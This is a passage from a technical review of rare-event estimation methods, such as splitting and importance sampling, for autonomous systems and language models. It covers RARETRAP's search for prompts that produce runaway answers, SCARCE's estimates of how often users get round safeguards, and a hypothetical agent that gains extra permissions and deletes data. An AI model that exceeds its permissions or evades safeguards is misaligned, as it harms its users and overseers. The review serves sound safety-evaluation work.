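In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) attribute that limit to the weights in the training step. When the proposal is far from the failures, a few episodes with huge weights dominate each update to the network. Their method, SPAIS, uses a Markov chain to select the training episodes and weights them all equally.

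It also softens the definition of failure, because a chain that accepted only failures would rarely find anything to accept. Each episode gets a factor between 0 and 1 from a smooth curve. With their setting, an episode exactly on the failure threshold gets 0.5, one that misses by 0.01 units gets 0.27, and one that misses by 0.05 gets less than 0.01. The method keeps a set of N episodes and repeats these steps:

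1. Simulate N new episodes under the current proposal, and store their scores and weights for the final estimate.
2. Multiply each new episode's weight by its smooth factor, and do the same for the kept episode it is paired with. Replace the kept episode with probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, or always if the new one is larger.
3. Train the network to make the disturbances in the kept episodes more probable in the states where they occurred.

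The final estimate uses the real definition of failure and ordinary importance weights. The softening affects only training, so it does not bias the estimate.

They tested it on the pendulum with continuous torques and on three larger systems. In the first, a car that uses a standard formula to keep its distance meets a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the program controls the pedestrian's movements and the car's perception errors. In the second, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder. In the third, an F-16 flying towards the ground has to pull up despite errors in its measured orientation and rotation. The table gives average errors over ten trials of 50,000 episodes.

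| Test | True probability | Steps | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy-gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

SPAIS was the most accurate in every test. In each state, its proposal is a single bell curve whose centre depends on the state. On the pendulum, the proposal pushes further in whichever direction the pendulum leans, so it covers falls in both directions. The policy-gradient method's 47% on the pendulum is close to what Corso and colleagues found with one proposal. On the two aircraft, the policy-gradient method missed about nine tenths of the failure probability.

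These are the strongest results for steering, but they come from short episodes with at most six disturbances per step. At least three of the four controllers follow hand-written rules or formulas. A trained policy may fail in more scattered and irregular places, and a single bell curve per state could miss some of them.

### Starting a Markov chain from a likely failure

Lipkis and Agogino used importance sampling in earlier work but gave it up because its variance was so sensitive to the choice of proposal. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), they use reinforcement learning only to find a starting point for a Markov chain. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. The chain starts from this sequence and changes it at random, which avoids a long search for the first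 failure.

Path sampling turns these samples into a probability. It uses a weighting like the one in neural bridge sampling, exp(−c · d), where d is how far the episode stayed from failure, with d = 0 for a failure. As c grows from 0, the average weight falls from 1 towards the failure probability p. The logarithm of the average weight falls at a rate equal to the average d under the current weighting, which can be estimated from the Markov chain's samples. Integrating this rate over all values of c gives −log p.

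The test case is a drone whose altitude changes at random at each of five steps. It fails if it drops 15 metres, which has a known probability of 9.85 × 10⁻¹². After 100,000 training episodes and 10 million further simulations, the estimate was about 8.6 × 10⁻¹², or 13% too low. Getting this close was partly luck, since one standard error corresponds to a factor of 1.8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the logarithm of the estimate was on average about 0.7 standard errors too high. By the ideal variance formula, adaptive splitting would reach a relative error of 10% with about 64,000 partial runs. In practice it would need more, because five steps leave few places to make copies.

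In Lipkis and Agogino's second example, a sign error in a drone's controller leaves narrow diagonal strips where the controller makes no correction. The method produced a large set of failures along these strips, while plain Monte Carlo found none with the same number of runs. In this example, they sampled failures but did not estimate how often the drone fails.

### Certifying a limit and searching a commercial planner

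*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, from 2026, alters only the starting conditions, but unlike the methods above, it produces an upper bound with a stated confidence. The defensive mixture makes this possible by capping every weight at some value W. With N episodes and 95% confidence, the bound is the sum of the estimate, a term that depends on the measured variance, and a term of about 8.6 · W/N.

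A simulated quadrotor broke its height limits about 1.37% of the time. With a million episodes and a confidence of 99.9999%, the method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain Monte Carlo. The gain would vanish for rare failures because W cannot be less than 1. For the corridor agent, the last term alone takes about 5 million episodes to shrink to a tenth of the failure probability, which is nearly as many as plain Monte Carlo requires for a relative error of 10%.

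Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. Although the title mentions importance sampling, the study finds failures and does not estimate how often they happen. In the test, another vehicle moves into the lorry's lane while noise distorts the lorry's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Plain Monte Carlo ran 2,000 episodes over 26 hours without a collision, which by the rule of three is consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.15%.

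After 1,000 episodes of training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes. A second method trained a diffusion model, which generates samples by removing noise in stages, on the most dangerous noise sequences found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but they were more varied and resulted from far more probable noise. The natural logarithm of the noise's probability density averaged −1,491 for the diffusion model and −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Under the assumed noise model, sequences like those from adaptive stress testing would practically never occur, so the 94.6% does not indicate the planner's failure rate. The noise model is an upper limit taken from a sensor requirement and was not fitted to a real sensor.

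The failures were still useful for diagnosis. Four of the nine collisions were unavoidable given how hard the lorry could brake, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

### Steering compared with splitting

Steering requires more access to the environment's probabilities than splitting does, as Kahn and Mann recognised in 1957, because the program must set each disturbance and calculate how likely it was. Splitting can use a traffic simulator that draws its own hidden random numbers, provided the simulator can save its state. But steering never restarts an episode in the middle, so it suits simulators that cannot save their state, and once training ends every episode can run on a separate machine.

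Steering is harder over long episodes because an episode's weight is the product of a factor from every step. Suppose the steering is good enough that every episode fails, but small errors multiply the weight at each step by an independent random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. After T steps, the estimate from one episode has a squared relative error of 1.01ᵀ − 1. Getting the relative error down to 10% takes 22 episodes when T is 20, about 630 when T is 200, and 2.1 million when T is 1,000. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps is 100 seconds of driving. In splitting, a particle's weight changes only when the program copies it or thins out the population, however many steps lie in between.

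The F-16 result shows that importance sampling can work over 200 steps. SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle mainly just before the aircraft began to pull up. Steps where the proposal doesn't change the probabilities multiply the weight by 1, so an episode with one dangerous moment is much easier to steer than one where danger builds up throughout.

When there are several kinds of failure, a steered simulation can miss one entirely, as happened with the pendulum. Splitting can also miss one if all the surviving particles descend from the same near-failure, but it starts from ordinary episodes, so those heading toward any kind of failure can pass the first threshold. Importance sampling also did far worse than splitting in Innes and Ramamoorthy's lane-change test.

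A badly learned v also harms steering more than splitting. Suppose a network's estimate of v in the corridor rises ninefold with each position towards failure, when the true v rises threefold. Adaptive splitting would be unaffected, because the network still ranks the states correctly. Steering by the same network makes a step towards failure 96% likely, and the variance of the estimate is infinite. If the network outputs v = 0 in a state from which the agent can fail, splitting remains unbiased, but steering never enters that state and its estimate leaves out every failure that passes through it.

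Theoretical results support the same conclusion. Cérou, Martel and Rousset (2022), in *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting*, compare the conditions under which each method stays efficient as failure becomes rarer. Importance sampling requires the importance function to be a smooth subsolution in Dean and Dupuis's sense. Splitting does not require smoothness. Adaptive splitting requires even less, because any increasing rescaling of the function will do and the condition has to hold only for routes that begin at the starting state or end in failure. They conclude that importance sampling is probably less robust in general. A newly trained estimate of v is therefore safer to use as a score for splitting than as a guide for steering.

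## Language-model agents, from 2024

A language model is also a policy. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the program draws one according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and an episode is one complete answer. The episode fails if a classifier or other test flags the finished answer as harmful, so v(x) is the probability that an answer continued from the text x will be flagged.

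Even a tiny v matters when a model is used heavily. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message happens about 2,500 times a day.

### What a program can save and restart

An unfinished answer is an easy state to save because it is only text. Whoever runs the model can copy the text and continue each copy, and the copies diverge because the program draws each new token at random. If the program always takes the most probable token instead, all the copies continue identically, as in a deterministic driving simulator, and the only randomness left is in the prompt. Some studies therefore draw prompts at random, while others fix the prompt and let the answer vary.

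Outsiders often cannot see the whole state. Many commercial models write hidden reasoning before they answer. Customers cannot copy this reasoning partway through, so they can only send new prompts and score the complete answers.

An agent is a language model that also runs commands, edits files and calls other programs, and each episode is a whole task. The state includes everything the agent has changed. If a program restores the agent's text but not its files, the restored agent works from text that doesn't match what is on the disk. The program can easily copy files, but it cannot unsend an email or return another company's database to an earlier state.

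### Rare tokens after random prompts

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested ways to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model produce a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable next token. The prompts were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, and the target probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method had enough compute for about 65,000 model runs, so plain Monte Carlo would nearly always have returned zero.

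ARC tried importance sampling, which drew more of the prompts that favoured the target token. It also tried fitting a distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculating how often that distribution would produce the target, without finding a prompt that did. ARC supports the second approach with the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Nobody can find a prompt that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of how often that hash appears. In the tests, however, importance sampling did better.

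That ranking depended on how ARC scored the methods. Its loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gave. ARC therefore passed every method's estimates through a fitted correction before scoring them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, objects that fitting this correction requires the true probabilities, which a real user does not have. It proposes a loss that stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate r, the loss is

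p^(α−2) · ∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running between p and r.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when r is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible and α is 1.5, the loss is 2.96 for an estimate that is either ten times too high or ten times too low. When α is 2, which gives ARC's loss, the values are 1.40 and 6.70 respectively. The loss is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their best estimate.

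The method with the lowest loss depends on α. With α at 1.5, a new splitting method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with ARC's main extrapolation method on the two-layer model. With α at 2, the extrapolation method had the lowest loss because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but should choose the loss function before seeing the results.

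The splitting method works on the 512 numbers from which the model computes its final token scores. The importance function is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Rising thresholds move the particles towards the target, while the gradient of a fitted distribution helps keep the numbers realistic. Even so, a set of 512 numbers may not correspond to any possible prompt. Some estimates for hexadecimal prompts were also far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails.

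### RARETRAP: testing a model from outside

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured whole answers rather than single bad tokens, which a filter can easily block. Using only prompts and replies, they looked for two kinds of answers that waste computation, those of at least 20,000 tokens and those that repeat themselves almost entirely.

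RARETRAP is a form of subset simulation, so it needs prompts that it can change slightly. It draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed transformation to turn them into 40 points in the token-embedding space of a small open model, the surrogate. It then replaces each point with the nearest token. The same 200 numbers always give the same prompt, usually one with no intended meaning.

RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and scores the answers, for example by length. At each threshold it keeps the 100 prompts with the highest-scoring answers and makes small changes to the numbers in them until it has 1,000 prompts again. It stops when at least a tenth of the answers count as failures.

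Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones. Among the open models, all tested with the same surrogate, the probability of an over-long answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 of its prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens, and the estimate was 3.35 in 10,000. That estimate took 3,700 prompts, and plain Monte Carlo with the same number would find about one failure on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of its over-long answers, the hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance before any visible text appeared.

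These figures apply to the surrogate's prompts. Replacing one surrogate with another changed the estimate for an older Nemotron model from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not to forecast how often customers will see the problem. In the four settings where they also ran plain Monte Carlo, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell inside the Monte Carlo 95% interval. They do not claim that RARETRAP is accurate for much rarer events, and their program does not correct for tied scores, which are likely when the score is a whole number of tokens.

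*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also uses subset simulation, but with thresholds on the internal state of a separate safety model. It estimates how often users get round a model's safeguards when a given fraction of them are trying to. Its estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the test cannot establish that the estimates are that accurate.

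### Copying unfinished answers

Liu and colleagues fix the prompt and let the answer vary, so they can copy answers partway through, as splitting does. They adapted the weighted-ensemble method from molecular simulation:

1. Start N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Extend each one by a few tokens, using the model's own unaltered probabilities.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups that should have similar chances of ending in failure.
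4. Give every group the same number of places, n, and add up the weight W of its members.
5. Fill the places by drawing members at random in proportion to their weights. The same member can fill several places. Give each copy a weight of W/n.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful ones.

Suppose there are eight unfinished stories, seven cheerful and one menacing, each with weight 1/8. Each group gets four places. Four of the cheerful stories continue with weight 7/32 each, and four copies of the menacing story continue with weight 1/32 each, so the total weight is still 1. If one of the four copies becomes toxic, it adds 1/32 to the estimate.

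The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, because drawing in proportion to weight preserves each group's expected contribution. Poorly chosen groups only increase the variance. Giving each group the same number of places is a simplification, since the weighted-ensemble rule given earlier would assign more copies to groups where the next few tokens change v most.

The ideal grouping would follow v, which is unknown. The score from the classifier that judges finished answers is a poor substitute early on, when a story that will turn nasty still reads like any other. Liu and colleagues therefore begin by grouping answers according to the model's internal state. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers for every token it processes. The researchers average one layer's lists over all the tokens written so far, then use a standard clustering method to group answers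 with similar averages. From the eighth checkpoint on, they group by the classifier's score instead, and neither way of grouping requires any training.

They first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. One prompt ends as a girl tries to open a huge old cabinet, "when suddenly". They estimated the probability of a toxic continuation from 1,048,576 complete stories, which gave a reference estimate of 1.24 in 100,000. That corresponds to 13 toxic stories, so the estimate has a relative error of about 28%. For a second prompt, about a rhinoceros, the reference estimate was 4.39 in 100,000.

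The two rival methods learn altered token probabilities that make toxic stories common, then correct for this with importance weights. Every method had 14,336 samples per run, and the table shows results for the cabinet story over 40 runs. The plain Monte Carlo row is calculated from the reference probability.

| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero |
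|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, classifier score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, internal state then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average for the version in the last row was 4.2% away from the reference, compared with 10.5% and 34.7% for its two rivals. These distances are not very informative, because the runs vary so much that even the best version's average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 25% of the true value. Every average in the table, including the one for random groups, is within about one standard error of the reference.

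The standard deviations are more informative. Plain Monte Carlo has 2.2 times the variance of the version in the last row, so it needs 2.2 times as many samples for the same accuracy. Grouping by the classifier's score alone gives a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo, as do both competing methods, though all three return zero much less often than it does.

A 2.2-fold saving is small for an event this rare, and a relative error of 10% would still take about 3.7 million samples. If danger built up gradually and the groups followed v exactly, five stages of splitting could reach a relative error of about 12% with the 14,336 samples of a single run. Either the internal state predicts v only roughly, or a story can turn toxic too suddenly for copying to help much.

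The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. For the rhinoceros story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until the reference probability rose from 4.39 to 28.9 in 100,000, then recalculated every estimate from the samples they already had. The weighted ensemble, with the same grouping as the last row of the table, gave 28.5. The two competing methods gave 11.3 and 12.1, because they had learned to produce the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now counted as failures.

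The evidence for larger models is more limited. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for various kinds of harmful content, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs per method. For disinformation, the reference probability was 2.59%, and the weighted ensemble gave 2.23% with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Plain Monte Carlo with as many samples would have a standard deviation of 0.50 points, so copying did not improve precision. For illegal goods, where the reference probability was 0.25%, the weighted ensemble's standard deviation was less than half of plain Monte Carlo's, though an estimate from only five runs is rough.

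### Altering the model and correcting for it

Other methods change the model until the failure is common, much as the methods in the previous section change the environment. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* trains an altered copy of the model, samples from the copy, and corrects the estimate with importance weights. Training pushes the copy towards the failure but penalises it for moving too far from the original, since the copy might otherwise learn only one way of failing.

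For simple events (such as the presence of particular tokens) with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, including the computing used for training. Individual estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

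Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study failures that extra training has made rare. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after that training, then shift them in the opposite direction until the failure is frequent. They estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate from these results, either by using importance weights or by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line.

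In the running example, the model completes one line of code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if it writes a comparison whose timing could leak them. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. Each estimate used up to about 1,000 labelled answers, for probabilities as low as about one in 100,000. Importance weights were more accurate than the straight line for short expressions that fail in only one way. For longer functions that fail in several ways, the weights sometimes produced large errors, and the straight line avoided the largest ones. But the line is not guaranteed to stay straight, so this version loses the unbiasedness of splitting.

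### Restarting agents that use tools

All the estimates above concern single answers. ARC noted in 2024 that the more realistic worries involve long chains of text or actions. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied agents acting over many steps, but the failures were common and the researchers measured them with plain repeated runs.

Shen and colleagues used an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B to fix real software bugs, with a limit of 100 steps. The agent succeeded in 68% of its attempts at 150 tasks. They took 47 failed runs from tasks that it solved between two and six times out of eight, restarted the agent from intermediate steps of those runs, and measured how often it succeeded. That frequency estimates s(x), where the state x includes the number of steps remaining.

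They rebuilt a state by opening a fresh container (an isolated software environment) and repeating the agent's recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the original record. They ignored harmless differences, such as times and temporary file names, and discarded the run if anything else differed. Every few steps, they saved an image of the container for later restarts.

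This worked for 70 of the 94 runs they tried. The others printed values that changed between executions, even though the containers had no network connection. An agent that browses the web or uses other companies' services would be even harder to restart. Discarding a quarter of the runs is acceptable when choosing examples to study. But a splitting program that discarded the states it could not restore would lose their weight, and its estimate would be too low on average if any of those states could lead to failure.

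They began with eight continuations from each saved step and added more where the chance of success changed sharply. Each curve took 331 continuations on average. In one run, the agent searched for the wrong part of the program at step 6, and successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none in 32, even though the search looked harmless.

Shen and colleagues used the curves to check a common way of diagnosing agents, in which another language model reads the transcript and marks the first mistake. Four such judges gave 162 labels. For 107 labels (66%), the measured chance of success did not drop at the labelled step. Only seven labels matched the largest drop, and 43 marked a step after the run was almost certainly lost. The two newest judges also marked a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs.

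The 66% probably overstates how many labels mark harmless steps. Shen and colleagues ran at least 16 continuations on each side of a label, and with 16, they would measure no drop about a third of the time even if the success rate really fell from 0.44 to 0.34. The success rate also had little room to fall at labels placed after the run was lost. But a second, weaker agent gave nearly the same result, with no drop at 63% of the labels tested.

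This is a reason to check a judge's ratings of the transcript against real restarts before using them as the importance function for splitting on agents. The shape of the curves is more encouraging, since in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, which would leave room for intermediate thresholds. In the other 17, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss, and splitting helps little when most of the risk is concentrated in one step.

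It can be tried with a practical number of episodes. For a failure as rare as the corridor agent's, with five equally good thresholds, a relative error of 50% takes about 800 partial runs, fewer than Shen and colleagues used for three of their curves. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 236,000 complete tasks for the same error.

A score is harder to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent deleted important data, has no natural measure of progress. It suggests guiding the search by a necessary condition. For example, an agent that destroys data after gaining extra permissions must at some point issue a delete command. Splitting could use gaining the permissions and issuing the command as thresholds, provided the program can restore the agent's files, permissions and running programs at both points.

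## How rare failures mislead the estimate

Suppose the corridor agent's sensor is dead at the start of one episode in 10,000, and the agent then fails at its first step. All other episodes go on as before. The true failure probability is now

1/10,000 + 0.9999/59,050 ≈ 1.17 in 10,000,

and the sensor causes about 85% of the failures. An engineer who does not know about the fault runs fixed-effort splitting with five thresholds and 4,000 particles per stage, the design that earlier gave a relative error of 10%.

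The sensor fault can happen only at the first step of an episode, so only the 4,000 particles of the first stage can have it. The chance that none of them has it is 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 67%. When that happens, the run measures only the gradual failures. A particle that has the fault crosses all five thresholds at once and adds about 1/4,000 to the estimate.

| Faults in the first stage | Share of runs | Estimate (per 10,000) | Compared with the true value |
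|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% | 0.17 | 6.9 times too low |
| 1 | 26.8% | 2.67 | 2.3 times too high |
| 2 | 5.4% | 5.17 | 4.4 times too high |
| 3 or more | 0.8% | 7.67 or more | at least 6.6 times too high |

The average over all runs is 1.17, so the method is unbiased, but no single run comes close to that value. The true relative error is about 135%.

Repeating the run a few times may not expose the problem. With three runs, there is a 30% chance that no particle has the fault, in which case the estimates will differ by only about 10%. That spread reflects only the kinds of failure that occurred. With ten runs, there is a 98% chance that at least one run will include the fault. On average, about three of the ten will, and their estimates will be at least 15 times as high as the rest. Discarding those estimates as outliers would remove the only evidence of the main risk.

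### Failures that skip the thresholds

Splitting cannot make the sensor fault easier to find, because no intermediate states lead up to it. Getting the relative error down to 10% would take about 730,000 first-stage particles, nearly as many as the 855,000 episodes that plain Monte Carlo needs. If 4,000 starts produce no sudden failure, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of 7.5 in 10,000 on the rate of such failures, which is 44 times the estimate.

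The simplest safeguard is to run plain episodes as well. Running 30,000 of them gives a 95% chance of at least one fault and takes 600,000 simulation steps, compared with 489,000 for the splitting run. If none of them fails, the 95% upper limit on the total failure probability is 1 in 10,000, about six times the splitting estimate.

Estimating how often a known fault causes failure takes far fewer episodes, because the engineer can switch the fault on, measure how often the agent then fails, and multiply that rate by the fault's natural frequency.

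Importance sampling can also miss one kind of failure, as it did when the pendulum in an earlier section fell only one way. Suppose a crosswind follows a bell curve, and a drone crashes if the wind is more than 4 standard deviations from its mean in either direction. The true probability of a crash is 6.3 in 100,000. An engineer who knows only about crashes to the right centres the altered wind 4 standard deviations above the mean. After 10,000 episodes, the estimate is typically 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, even though its estimated relative error is only 2%.

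The altered wind blows past −4 in about six of every 10¹⁶ episodes. A single such episode would have a weight of at least 26 billion and would push the estimated probability above two million. The estimator is unbiased only because its expected value includes these episodes, which are too rare to expect in practice.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, explain this explosion in the weights and give a way to find every region that matters. Their method applies when a failure means that a network's output exceeds some limit and the network's inputs follow a bell curve:

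1. Find the most probable input that causes a failure.
2. Draw a flat boundary through it, at right angles to the direction in which the inputs become less probable (after rescaling them to have equal spread). Exclude everything beyond the boundary.
3. Search what is left for the next most probable failure, and repeat until no failures remain.
4. Sample from a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each point found.

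These points are called dominating points. For the drone, they are +4 and −4, and if half of the samples are centred on each, a crash to the left has a weight of at most 0.0007. The search is exact because networks with common activation functions are made of linear pieces, which an optimisation program can search systematically. But the search covers only a single prediction. In a driving episode, the network's output goes into a simulator, which produces the network's next input, and this repeats hundreds of times. The optimisation program would therefore need equations for the simulator as well.

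### Reporting an upper bound

When nobody can find all the failure regions, it may be better to estimate an upper bound on p. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that general-purpose methods can badly underestimate a risk without standard checks detecting the error. They propose Deep-PrAE, which learns a set of inputs that contains every failure and then estimates the probability of that set.

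The method relies on orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that making any input more severe never turns a failure into a success. Suppose the inputs are gust strength and brake delay. If one simulated episode is safe, every episode with a weaker gust and a shorter delay must be safe too. Deep-PrAE treats every combination of inputs that the simulations have not shown to be safe as a possible failure, and trains a network to learn the boundary of this set. It then finds the dominating points of the learned set and uses importance sampling to estimate the set's probability.

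If the network is poor, the boundary is too wide and the bound is higher than necessary, but still correct. Similarly, if the corridor's sensor fault were among the inputs, it would count as a possible failure until someone simulated it, so the bound would include it.

The method's weak point is its assumption of monotonicity, which a trained policy need not satisfy. The policy might slow down in a strong gust but stay at full speed in a moderate one and crash as a result. The method would then treat the moderate gust as safe, and the bound could be too low.

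### When all the particles die out

With 20 particles per stage in the original corridor, 39% of runs reach a stage where no particle crosses the threshold and return an estimate of zero. This almost never happens with 100 particles.

When many runs are averaged, the estimates of zero offset the estimates that are too high. If an engineer mistakes the zeros for program crashes and leaves them out, the average is 1.6 times too high with 20 particles per stage.

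López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use splitting to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from a disruption. Their thresholds mark recognisable stages, such as degraded service, so they cannot always move the thresholds closer together when a stage is difficult. Instead, the program keeps starting simulations from the saved states until a target number have crossed the next threshold or the total computing budget runs out. The fraction that crossed then needs the small correction given earlier for stages that stop on a success.

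The algorithm returns zero if its budget runs out before it finishes. An upper limit would be more informative. Suppose particles have crossed three thresholds with probability 1/9 each, and none of 4,000 attempts has crossed the fourth. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/4,000 for the fourth stage, so the limit for all four stages is 3/4,000 × 1/729, or about 1 in a million. This limit covers only routes through the saved states, and accounting for uncertainty in the first three fractions would make it somewhat larger.

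### Many failures from few ancestors

A splitting run may end with 500 failed particles that all descend from three of its starting particles. The 500 differ in their last few seconds but have only three early histories among them. If the danger arose early, the relative error is closer to 1/√3, or 58%, than to 1/√500, or 4%.

Some loss of ancestors is unavoidable. Under ideal conditions, discarding one particle at a time leaves descendants of about one in every 1 + ln(1/p) starting particles, where p is the failure probability. If p is one in a million, that is about 68 ancestors out of 1,000 particles, but only one or two out of 20. Discarding more particles at each step loses more ancestors. At the corridor's failure probability, discarding one particle at a time leaves one ancestor in 12, whereas the five-threshold design leaves about one in 27.

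López and Azarbahram point out that the usual error formula ignores the dependence that copying creates between stages. The program should therefore label each particle with the starting particle it descends from and record how many different starting particles led to failures. With a fixed number of copies per crossing, descendants of different starting particles don't affect one another, so the engineer can add up the failed weight for each starting particle and calculate the error from the variation between these totals. With fixed effort or adaptive thresholds, copies of one particle can take another's place, so the engineer has to repeat the whole run and calculate the error from the variation between runs.

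Using more particles and dividing the starting conditions into groups both help. If crashes in rain and crashes in low sun both matter, the engineer can run splitting separately for each condition, so that particles from one kind of crash don't replace those from the other. The engineer then combines the results, weighting each by how often its condition occurs.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

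Even in plain Monte Carlo, where episodes are independent, the confidence interval is often misleading. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares the textbook interval, which is based on the normal distribution, with several alternatives. The table gives three kinds of 95% interval for the expected number of failures. Dividing an interval's endpoints by the number of episodes gives the interval for the failure probability.

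| Failures observed | Textbook | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 82 to 122 | 81 to 122 |

(The exact upper limit for zero failures is 3.7 here and not 3 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.)

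When the expected number of failures is 1, the textbook interval contains the true failure rate only 63% of the time, mostly because 37% of tests have no failures and give an interval of zero width. Wilson's interval is much better, but its coverage falls to about 84% when the expected number of failures is just under 0.18. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the stated coverage must be guaranteed.

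Bai and Lam note that it is circular to justify the textbook interval by pointing to, say, 30 observed failures, because concluding that about 30 were expected already relies on the kind of approximation in question. They therefore construct two new intervals that are always valid and simple enough to analyse. These are too wide for practical use, but analysing them shows that the textbook interval has roughly the right width once there are many failures. An engineer can also decide in advance to continue testing until 30 failures have occurred. The exact interval for that rule runs from 0.67 to 1.39 times the estimate, but the length of the test cannot be known beforehand.

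Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough is less safe. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that the estimate and the width of its interval are correlated. A test that happens to have few failures early on gets a low estimate and a narrow interval, so it stops while the estimate is still too low. Recalculating an exact interval after every episode does not prevent this.

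A survey of the default settings of current tools counted a method as sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. Five of the eight tools that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs used a sound method, compared with two of the ten that continue until they reach a requested margin. In one of the survey's examples, with a rare but very large reward, a 95% textbook interval from 500 runs contained the true average about 39% of the time, which is also the chance that an outcome with probability 1 in 1,000 appears at least once in 500 runs.

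Budde and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs in advance from the exact interval. For a margin of ±0.01 with 95% confidence, this takes at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 using Hoeffding's inequality. Another sound procedure uses part of the allowed error for a rough first interval, then calculates from it how many further runs are needed. For rare failures, the margin should be relative to p, and there are separate sequential methods for this.

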